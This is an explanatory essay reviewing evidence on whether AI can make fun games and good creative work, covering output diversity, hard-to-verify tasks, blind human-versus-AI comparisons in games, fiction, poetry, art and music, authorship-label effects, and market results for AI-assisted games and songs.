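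They also examined the metaphors for time more closely. The original study described two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent used a river, but only 13.6 percent used a weaver, fewer than used a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, including a candle and a glacier. So the models did produce other metaphors, but they seldom settled on one of them. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics the researchers tried.

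Neither study collected answers from people, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Rivers are an old metaphor for time, and a group of human writers might rely on them heavily too. The studies therefore don't show how much less varied the models' answers are than people's.

Sameness matters more for some requests than for others. A person who wants one metaphor for a birthday card may be happy with a river. If a million people all get a river, that is a problem, but none of them can see it from their own answer. A teacher who reads thirty of their essays will notice it at once. If the task includes being different from other people's results, then judging each work on its own leaves out part of the target.

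Models that learn from people can still produce varied work if the training or the prompt encourages it. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed preference training so that good stories counted for more when they differed from other stories written for the same prompt. Their best model had only 8 billion parameters, but its stories were about as varied as a collection of human ones and similar in quality to GPT-4o's. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone also made answers more varied.

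### The dispute over tasks that are hard to check

Jason Wei's "verifier's law" predicts that AI will improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key, for instance, makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark. Similarly, people spend weeks comparing stories to train a reward model, which can then score thousands of new ones in minutes. Scoring stories this way still doesn't fully meet two of Wei's conditions, because people don't all agree on what a good story is and the scores correlate only loosely with quality.

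Andrej Karpathy explains in *Verifiability* that a machine can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. Writing a short story easily meets the first two requirements, so only the reward is a problem. Making a game is harder because someone or something has to play each attempt. Karpathy thinks progress on tasks without an automatic reward has to come from weaker methods, such as imitation, or from skills that happen to carry over from checkable tasks.

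People disagree about whether fun and beauty belong in this debate. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sets artistic tasks aside because they have no objective standard. Anruigu takes nearly the opposite view, that uncheckable problems are rare and most are just hard to check because the available measures are subjective or noisy. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks that are hard to evaluate because the goal is unclear from those where the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has met it. "Make good art" has an unclear goal, while "make a game that these forty children will choose again next week" has a clear one that takes a week to check. Collecting more verdicts from people can solve the second problem, but it can't settle whose taste should count in the first.

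Recent evidence about hard-to-check work comes mostly from AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated this work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, and models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

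Models started from a low level on some of these tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which resembles judging art more than writing code does.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. In their own trial, AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. A widening gap is compatible with METR's findings, since AI can improve at both kinds of task while the gap grows. For example, if a model goes from 50 to 95 on checkable tasks and from 20 to 35 on open-ended ones, the gap doubles from 30 to 60. One round of rejected papers shows only that there is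 a gap, so Kapoor and colleagues will need to repeat the trial with newer models, as they plan to, to show that it is growing.

Verdicts like "useful" and "rejected" can also hide progress. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research task to 12 models from a three-year period. Steady partial improvement, which a pass-or-fail test would have missed, led to what looked like a sudden new ability. That is only one task, but the point applies to creative work too. If readers reject every novel a machine writes, comparing this year's rejected novels with last year's could still show whether the machine is improving.

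Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that hard-to-verify tasks leave him uncertain about AI's future, and his examples include writing a novel, planning a mission to Mars and making a scientific discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method (quoted in Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*). These tasks are hard to verify for different reasons. A mission to Mars has a clear result, but finding it out takes years and costs billions. A reader can judge a novel in a week, and a player can judge a small game in an afternoon. Researchers can therefore collect many verdicts on creative work, though people disagree about it far more than two engineers would about whether a spacecraft had landed.

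## Blind comparisons of human and machine work

In a blind comparison, people judge works by humans and machines without knowing who made which, so the maker's reputation can't sway them. Some of these experiments ask people which work they prefer, and others ask which one a machine made. Only the first question bears directly on whether a machine can make a good game or story, because people write many bad poems, and a machine's bad poem can easily pass for one of them.

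### Games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested a request very close to "make a fun game". They asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to redesign seven plain black-and-white games, including one resembling *Pong*, "to be much more creative, engaging, and fun to play". For each game, Sonnet wrote a paragraph of ideas, which another model, Opus 4.8, turned into a playable game. Human designers also worked through Opus 4.8, but they could send it three rounds of messages and try the game between rounds, while the AI designer sent one message and never played anything.

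The designers were 296 amateurs and 180 people with creative jobs, 51 of them in video games. Players named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. A random draw set the price, and players paid it only if it was below their limit, so they had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them. The amateurs offered an average of 37 cents for each other's games and 47 cents for the AI's. Another 549 players also preferred the AI's games to the professionals', and rated them more fun, more creative and more polished.

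The gaps were modest. The AI's ten-cent lead over amateurs was 0.31 standard deviations, so if offers follow bell curves, a random offer for an AI game beats a random offer for an amateur's game about 59 percent of the time. Its lead over professionals was 0.16 standard deviations, or about 55 percent. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no group of human designers whose best games beat the AI's best.

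The AI's advantage seems to have come from its ideas. Its single message averaged 235 words, compared with 89 words in total for a professional and 60 for an amateur. Both groups had expected their own games to sell for more, but changed their minds after reading the AI's idea and before playing its game. Since a model wrote all the code, the experiment shows little about what a professional could make with a month and their own tools. It is still strong evidence that a machine can act on a request for fun, even when the request doesn't define "fun".

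### Fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, commissioned excerpts of up to 450 words from 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each excerpt had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The writers were given 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style, and a detailed description of the content. Three models from 2024 received the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, on the author's complete works.

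The 28 writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs. They chose the one that was better written or, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make the gaps sound larger than they are. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability *p*, their ratio is

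(*p* / (1 − *p*))²

because it divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 27 percent of the time. Converted in this way, the shares choosing the AI excerpt are:

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: closer in style | 29% | 74% |
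| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: closer in style | 51% | 80% |

The style result is unsurprising, because the fine-tuned model had trained on each author's complete works while the writers had 20 samples. The model's win on quality is more impressive, but the writers were imitating someone else instead of using their own voices, and neither side had to decide what to write about because the instructions specified it.

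It is also unclear why the trained writers changed their minds. AI-detection software flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, and the trained writers tended to dislike the prompted excerpts that the software rated most likely to be AI-written. Clichés may have made those excerpts both worse and easier to detect, or the writers may have recognised AI prose and marked it down. Cliché density accounted for only 16 percent of the link between detection and dislike, so the second explanation remains possible.

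A much larger test followed in March 2026, when The New York Times published a quiz called "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?" (Tures, in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*). More than 86,000 readers took part, and according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54 percent preferred the AI's writing. The newspaper had asked an AI to choose a strong piece of existing writing and write its own version. Leddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, picked the human passage in three of the five pairs, but thought some of the human samples weren't especially good and that one would be familiar to any reader of modern American poetry. With so many people taking part, chance variation among readers could shift the result by only a fraction of a percentage point. But five pairs are too few to represent writing in general, and another five might have reversed the result.

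Human translations did slightly better than AI translations in a study of recent novels. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, had 15 avid readers compare published English translations of 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels with AI versions. The readers identified the source correctly in only 17 of 30 guesses, but tended to prefer the version they believed was human. Model judges and other automatic measures favoured the AI translations, so a developer who relied on them would have misjudged what these readers preferred.

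### Poetry, pictures and music

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the best-known poetry experiments, using ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model. In the first, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet and five AI imitations (Smithsonian Magazine). They did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. In the second, people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty and originality, and tended to prefer the AI's. Few participants read poetry often. Porter and Machery suggested that people liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand.

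In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis showed that a simple rule about stanzas and rhymes could identify about 88 percent of the AI poems. People could therefore have learned to spot them quickly from a few labelled examples. Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation and thinks preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be reasonable. He also suspects that more accessible poets, such as Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker, would have done better than T. S. Eliot.

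The same year, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. About 11,000 people took part, and Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* gives their median score as 60 percent. When they also named a favourite, the two most popular pictures were by AI, as were six of the top ten.

The preference for AI pictures was much weaker than the top ten suggests. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed the answers in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) and found that 55.6 percent of favourites were AI pictures. Since 26 of the 50 pictures were by AI, people choosing at random would have picked one 52 percent of the time.

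Some viewers saw flaws that others missed. An artist friend of Alexander's complained that the ornaments on one AI picture of a ruined gateway looked detailed but made no sense. Professional artists scored 66 percent on average, so training seems to help a little. Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, endorses a different objection, that the quiz measured reactions to image files without any context. The missing context matters a lot for a painting whose size and surface are part of its effect, but less for a digital illustration.

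The music tests mostly measure whether songs sound human. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners compared pairs of songs on a public website, and several AI systems scored higher for realism than human songs. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used songs that ordinary users had made with Suno, a commercial generator. Listeners were better at picking out the AI song when it was paired with a similar human song. A test that pairs an AI ballad with a human punk song may therefore make AI music seem harder to detect than it is. Neither result shows whether people would choose to hear the AI songs again.

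### The same work under another name

A blind test leaves out anything people value about the maker. To measure that, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans kept the work the same and changed only the label in 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, with more than 27,000 people reading pieces by ChatGPT. Learning that AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average (Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*). The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration with a person, but nothing they tried reliably removed the penalty.

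The penalty has two possible explanations. Readers may value human authorship for its own sake, in which case a better text wouldn't remove the penalty. Or they may be unsure how good a text is and treat "AI" as a sign of low quality, in which case the penalty should shrink as they come across better AI writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* supports the first explanation, since it found that the label lowered ratings by making the writing seem less authentic. In one experiment in the paper's *Online Appendix*, the label also stopped lowering ratings once the researchers accounted for how much effort readers thought the story had taken. This evidence isn't conclusive, because readers may judge a story inauthentic or low-effort because they dislike it.

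In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for the AI label when 254 people read one of two very short AI stories. Average ratings out of seven were 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI's and 4.37 with no author line. People thought the story had taken about two and a half hours to write when it was credited to a human, and six minutes when it was credited to an AI. The study was too small to contradict the earlier experiments, because the difference between the human and AI labels has a margin of error of about 0.44 points either way and a 6.2 percent penalty would be only 0.29 points.

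Language models show the same bias more strongly. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) tested 556 people and 13 AI models on passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them, sometimes with the labels swapped. The bias towards whatever was labelled human was 13.7 percentage points among the people and 34.3 among the models. Anyone who uses a model to compare human and machine writing should therefore hide who wrote each text.

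A label can also raise a rating. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners rated music 3.15 on average when it was labeled as a soundtrack, 2.87 when it was labeled as AI, and 2.89 when it had no label. The soundtrack label therefore seems to have raised ratings more than the AI label lowered them.

Labels made no detectable difference for games. Conlon and Schwardmann's players offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human ones when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. This fits the idea that people care less about who made a game than about who wrote a poem. But these players were spending money instead of giving ratings, and they took part two or three years after most of the readers in the ChatGPT experiments, so something other than the medium may explain the different result.

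People still guess who made a work when the label is hidden. In Alexander's picture test, people believed their own favourite was human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while others believed this of the same pictures 54.6 percent of the time. Among those who most disliked AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and four-fifths of that group thought a person had made it. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people liked a picture because they thought it was human-made or thought it was human-made because they liked it. In the poetry experiment, people who rated a poem highly were also more likely to say a human wrote it. They rated the poem before they were asked to guess, so they couldn't have revised the rating to match their answer, but they may have started to suspect a human or a machine while reading.

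### Who picked the works

If someone hand-picks the works for a blind comparison, the result partly depends on that person's skill at picking. Suppose a machine's typical picture is one standard deviation worse than a typical human picture, and the quality of both varies equally. The best of 20 machine pictures will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations better than the machine's typical picture. Someone who can spot it will therefore have a picture about 0.9 standard deviations better than the typical human one.

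The tests differ a great deal in this respect:

| Test | Machine works | Human works |
|---|---|---|
| Games (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Every game from one standard prompt | Every professional's game and a random sample of amateurs' |
| Fiction (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | One excerpt per model for each author | Commissioned for the test |
| Poetry (Porter and Machery) | The first five poems for each poet | Five lesser-known poems by each poet |
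| Pictures (Alexander) | Hand-picked from AI artists' work | Hand-picked, mostly well-regarded works |
| New York Times quiz | An AI's own versions of the human passages | Passages an AI had chosen |

Selection can't explain the machines' success with games, fiction excerpts or poetry, because nobody picked out the best outputs. It matters much more for the pictures, because artists chose which AI images to submit and Alexander then rejected those with garbled text or misshapen hands, along with most images in a familiar AI style. Furret therefore argues in *Some musings on AI creative writing* that such tests don't show how people would react to AI art in general. Alexander makes much the same point, suggesting that people who hate AI art may be tired of the bad images they see every day.

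Whether selection makes a test unfair depends on the task. An art director who picks one sketch out of 20 would do the same with a machine's pictures, so a test of selected work is right for that director, but not for someone who wants to use the first picture that appears.

### A minute of play, a page of prose

The game players usually spent about a minute on each game, and the fiction judges read a page or two. That is long enough to judge an idea or a prose style, but not to find out whether a game is still fun after an hour, when, on Koster's theory, players may have nothing left to learn. FlowingData (2026) made a similar objection to the New York Times quiz, pointing out that isolated passages don't need sustained coherence and guessing that longer ones would favour human writers for now.

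Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a novel has to sustain the same voice and quality as an excerpt, so excerpts are a meaningful test of part of what a novelist does. They also say that the models of the time couldn't manage the plot and themes of a long narrative unaided. *StoryScope* (2026) identifies habits that show only in whole stories. AI stories state their themes more explicitly, follow a single plotline and leave fewer loose ends, while human stories move around in time more and have more subplots. A tidy plot isn't necessarily worse, but someone who has read ten such stories may be able to predict the next. In a test with one excerpt per author, readers don't see enough of the pattern to tire of it.

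### Can ordinary readers judge?

Chakrabarty's prompted models pleased general readers and disappointed trained writers, so the verdict depends on who judges. Liu argues in *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* that the average person can't reliably judge creative writing by today's models. Liu had trouble judging a sample from an OpenAI model because it was metafiction, fiction about fiction, which Liu rarely reads and generally dislikes. Most people lack experience with most genres. Experts may be biased, since writers may not want a machine to succeed and people who build language models may want it to.

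An experiment from the 1920s supports Liu's doubts about untrained readers. The critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the poets' names. As Davis recounts, quoting George Orwell, they praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell took this as proof that many poetry lovers can't tell good poems from bad. But the experiment shows only that the students disagreed with Orwell and the critics of the day, so his conclusion depends on the critics being right.

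The general readers in Chakrabarty's study also disagreed a lot about whether the prompted AI excerpt or the human one was better written. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Their overall preference can still be meaningful. If every reader independently picked the AI excerpt 70 percent of the time, whatever the pair, the measure would be zero, yet a machine that wrote for those readers would please most of them. Low agreement means that readers can't reliably identify which excerpts are the exceptions.

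In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon looked at the reasons people gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow. Trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery. The two groups were partly judging different things. Someone who wants an absorbing story for a train journey can reasonably prefer the lay judges' standard, and pleasing those readers is a legitimate task, as long as nobody mistakes success at it for literary merit.

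Expert verdicts can change too. In *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, Sumner writes that Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers fooled the experts of his time, yet Sumner, who claims no great skill as a critic, now finds them plainly inferior. Trained readers may likewise later notice faults in fine-tuned prose that they now miss.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them which excerpts were by AI. Many who had preferred the AI's writing lost confidence in their own taste, and some began to value writing for the process and the author's intentions instead of the quality of the text. These writers may have discovered what they had always cared about, or changed their standard because they disliked the result. Either way, a machine would not meet the new standard by writing better.

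## How AI-made games and music fare with the public

The open market can show whether people will buy a game, finish it and tell their friends about it, which a minute of play in an experiment can't. By late 2026, players could choose from thousands of games made partly with AI. But reviews, charts and often the knowledge that a developer used AI also affect what people buy, so commercial results reflect more than the quality of a work.

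### Slotbound

*Slotbound*, the first game by a solo developer working under the name Optima Arch, came out in mid-November 2026 on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. Players spin a slot machine to summon soldiers, who then fight waves of enemies automatically. According to GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam*, it sold more than 200,000 copies in six days and grossed nearly $1.33 million in its first week. That is less than $7 a copy, while Stewart (2026), in *Slotbound Sold 200,000 Copies on Steam in Its First Week*, gives the price as $9.99, so many buyers presumably had a discount or lived in a country with lower prices.

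Optima Arch had almost no programming experience. Berlik (2026) explains in *Stworzył swoją pierwszą grę z pomocą AI i osiągnął ogromny sukces* that AI helped mainly with the code, but also with the visuals and promotional material. The developer designed the rules, tested the game, fixed bugs, balanced the difficulty, and checked and refined everything the AI produced. Stewart says this took about eight months, while Optima Arch says it took just over a year. Both may be right, since PlayGround.ru's *Разработчик без опыта в геймдеве создал на ИИ успешный азартный рогалик Slotbound* also gives eight months, but for a free demo released in July.

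The AI mostly did smaller jobs on *Slotbound* that had clearer tests, such as writing code that makes the slot machine spin correctly, while Optima Arch decided whether the game was fun. So the game is not an example of a machine carrying out the request "make a fun game". Players seem to have liked the parts that the developer designed. もぐ水 (2026), in *『スロットバウンド*, suggests that the game caught on because soldiers have random traits and can absorb one another's skills, so players keep experimenting with teams for the next boss. An AI might have invented good rules too, as Sonnet did when it redesigned the seven plain games, but nobody asked it to here.

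Reports of players' ratings conflict. GamesRadar+ says that 91 percent of reviews were positive, while Stewart, writing two days earlier, put the figure at 78 percent of 1,832 reviews. Steam can show a score for all reviews or for one language, which may explain the gap. Either way, most reviewers liked the game, but by Stewart's count, fewer than one buyer in a hundred had written a review. People unsure about slot machines could also try the demo before deciding whether to buy, so the reviews come mostly from people who already expected to enjoy this kind of game.

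Optima Arch released nine updates in the first few days, most of them in response to players' reports. After players had paid for the game, the developer was still finding out what they wanted.

### Games that players turned against

*Vapor World: Over the Mind* is a difficult 2D action game from the studio ALIVE Inc. More than 100,000 people had added it to their Steam wishlists before it went on sale, still unfinished, in August 2026. A day later, only 25 percent of its reviews were positive, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 25% positive Steam reviews, Soulslike dev realizes people hate AI slop*. Many reviewers complained about the voices and cutscenes, which the studio had used AI to make. The director, Young Kim, had hoped AI would let the team achieve more than it could afford and concentrate on the game itself. Kim conceded that if the game seemed to lack effort, that was "a fair reading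 of what is on screen".

House House, the studio behind the cooperative game *Big Walk*, admitted in November that it had consulted language models about bugs late in development and adapted some of their code. It estimated that this affected "well under 0.1%" of the game's code. GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* reports that refunds and bad reviews followed. The game played exactly as it had the day before, so its quality can't explain the change in reception. Players may have been objecting to the use of AI, or to learning about it late. House House had put no notice on the game's Steam page because Valve, which runs Steam, doesn't ask developers to disclose AI-generated code or the use of chatbots.

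The admission came to light after 19 jurors for the Independent Games Festival, which gives out some of the best-known awards for small studios, refused to vote for any game made with generative AI. Wen (2026), in *It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of*, notes that they were speaking for themselves and not for the festival. Their reasons included harm to workers and the environment. Those may be good reasons to withhold an award, but they have nothing to do with whether a game is fun. Hume wanted critics to be free from prejudice, and a juror who rules out a game before playing it can't tell a developer whether it is any good.

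Wen also reports that most of the public backlash has been about pictures and sound, while opinion in the industry is split over code. *Slotbound* doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because its developer used AI for visuals as well and said so before release.

Dean called the game Yuji Horii made in half an hour "a bit of a wake-up call", but it demonstrates only speed. Half an hour leaves hardly any time for the testing and balancing that Optima Arch did by hand. Horii has been designing popular games since the 1980s, so even if players loved this one, they might be responding to his judgement about what to ask for and what to keep.

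### Half of new releases

These games made the news because something unusual happened to them. Most games made with AI attract no attention at all, and there are a great many of them. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* counts the games whose Steam pages carry a notice about AI:

| Year of release | Games with an AI notice | Share of games checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 163 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 1,892 | 11.2% |
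| 2025 | 3,891 | 20.1% |
| 2026 so far | 12,611 | 41.0% |

In October 2026 the share of new Steam releases that disclosed AI use reached 49.9 percent, according to a community analysis described in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). These figures depend on developers' honesty and leave out games like *Big Walk*, so the true share is probably higher. They also count a game with one AI-generated picture the same as a game that a model wrote entirely.

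Sulka Haro, who runs a game studio, compared sales of games with and without AI notices in a census of 53,597 Steam games released between July 2023 and July 2026. According to GamesRadar+, almost none of the games in either group make money. The top 1 percent of all games took about 94 percent of the estimated revenue, so an average game in the top 1 percent earned about 1,500 times as much as an average game outside it.

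An analysis by the data company Game Oracle was less encouraging for developers who use AI. It covered nearly 10,000 paid games from 2025, 17.9 percent of which had an AI notice. PC Games' *Nicht nur bei Slop* (2026) reports that those games had fewer reviews on average and were slightly more likely to have none. The differences were small across the whole sample but much clearer when the company compared games released in the same month with similar concepts, publishers and developers.

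The two findings are compatible. If nearly every game fails, two groups will have similar failure rates even when one typically gets 20 reviews and the other gets 30. Neither analysis shows how many buyers liked a game. Haro estimated revenue from the number of reviews, and Game Oracle's results, as PC Games reports them, are also about the number of reviews, which is only a rough guide to how many people bought a game.

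A gap between the groups also doesn't show that the notice drove buyers away. Kano (2026), in *Steamでは「AI使用開示作品」の売上が低い傾向あり*, raises this doubt about a similar analysis, suggesting that many of the games with notices were likely to sell poorly from the start. Someone who makes a game in a weekend is more likely to use AI for the art and to skip testing and marketing. Matching games by concept and developer experience removes some of this difference, but nobody can match them by how much care went into them.

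### AI songs on streaming services

As with games, many AI-generated songs are released but few people listen to them. The streaming service Deezer, which uses software to detect such songs, announced in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 a day, or 34 percent of all new tracks. They accounted for about 0.5 percent of listening. Deezer also judged that up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that people used bots to play the songs and collect royalties. If so, genuine plays of AI songs may have made up as little as 0.15 percent of all listening.

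The comparison is too harsh on AI songs because new uploads compete with decades of recorded music, and most new songs by people also go almost unheard. A fair test would compare AI songs with human songs released on the same day by equally unknown artists.

A few AI songs have done well. "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached the top of Billboard's chart of country song downloads in the United States. It needed only about 3,000 sales because few people still buy downloads, so its ranking is weak evidence that Americans enjoy AI country music.

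### The same songs in eight worlds

Even an honest chart with millions of buyers is a poor measure of quality, because people copy one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured how much this matters in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website called Music Lab, and 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, took part. It worked like this:

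1. Visitors saw a list of 48 songs by little-known bands.
2. They could play any song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it free.
3. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, or "worlds", also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

All eight worlds started with the counts at zero, and nobody could see what was happening in the other worlds. The songs were identical and the visitors were similar, so if a song did well in one world and badly in another, the difference had to come from chance and from people's reactions to the counts.

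The researchers ran the experiment twice. The songs appeared in random order in the first run. In the second, they appeared in each world from most to least downloaded, which made the counts harder to ignore. The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between every pair of worlds. For instance, a song with 2, 4 and 6 percent of the downloads in three worlds has differences of 2, 2 and 4 percentage points, so its unpredictability is about 2.7 points.

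Visible counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in the second run. The best songs, those most popular in the group without counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. The rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 in the group without counts but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five without counts had only about a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five with them.

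A simple model shows how luck can grow this way. Suppose that two equally good games have sold one copy each, and each new customer picks one with a probability equal to its share of sales so far. After 1,000 customers, every possible split is equally likely, so one game ends up with at least 90 percent of the new sales about one time in five. If the customers ignored one another and tossed coins, a split of 55–45 or wider would happen less than one time in 500. Real customers have their own opinions, so the model overstates the effect, but Steam does show them best-seller charts and review counts.

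In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity counts, so that visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. Many songs kept their false success or failure, but the very best ones eventually recovered.

*Slotbound*'s sales are therefore good evidence that it isn't a terrible game, and its reviews add to that evidence. But its sales are only weak evidence that it is better than a similar game that sold 500 copies, because *Slotbound* might also have sold 500 if a different handful of people had played it early on.

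Music Lab measured quality by what visitors downloaded when they couldn't see one another's choices. Those downloads reflect shared taste more than artistic merit, so the experiment can't show whether the songs a critic would rate best would also have avoided failure.

### Work, label or editor

One AI-assisted game could do better than another because of luck, the quality of the work, people's attitudes to AI, or the skill of the person who chose and edited what the AI produced.

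| | Quality of the work | Attitudes to AI | Choosing and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slotbound* | Players enjoyed building teams | People who object to AI could see the notice and stay away | The developer designed the rules and checked the AI's output |
| *Vapor World* | The cutscenes may simply be bad | Reviewers may have marked it down for using AI at all | The studio reviewed the AI's work and released it anyway |
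| *Big Walk* | Can't explain the change | The likeliest cause, along with anger at the late admission | Can't explain the change |

Attitudes toward AI matter partly because they affect who buys a game. GamesRadar+ mentions a survey in which 31 percent of Steam users had a problem with AI in games and 43 percent were fine with it. A notice that a game uses AI lets people who object avoid it, so its reviewers should be more tolerant of AI than players in general. This might explain why *Big Walk*, which hardly used AI but carried no notice, suffered a backlash while a game that used AI throughout got good reviews. But *Vapor World* carried a notice and still did terribly, so its reviewers probably also disliked what they saw and heard.

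Separating the machine's contribution from the editor's is even harder. Optima Arch might never have finished a game without AI, but the AI depended on Optima Arch for rules to program and for the feedback that a level was too hard. Wen quotes a developer who finds that AI coding leaves more time to think about why a feature belongs in a game instead of how to build it. If that is common, AI may improve some games without contributing any of the good ideas.

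An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give players either an unedited AI-made game or a version edited by a person, with or without a notice about AI. The difference in ratings between the two versions would measure the effect of the editing, and the difference with and without the notice would measure the effect of attitudes to AI. Ratings of the unedited game without a notice would show how good the machine's own work was. Experiments with labels on stories have already done part of this. Sales don't allow the same comparison, because a shop sells only one version of each game and customers choose what to play.
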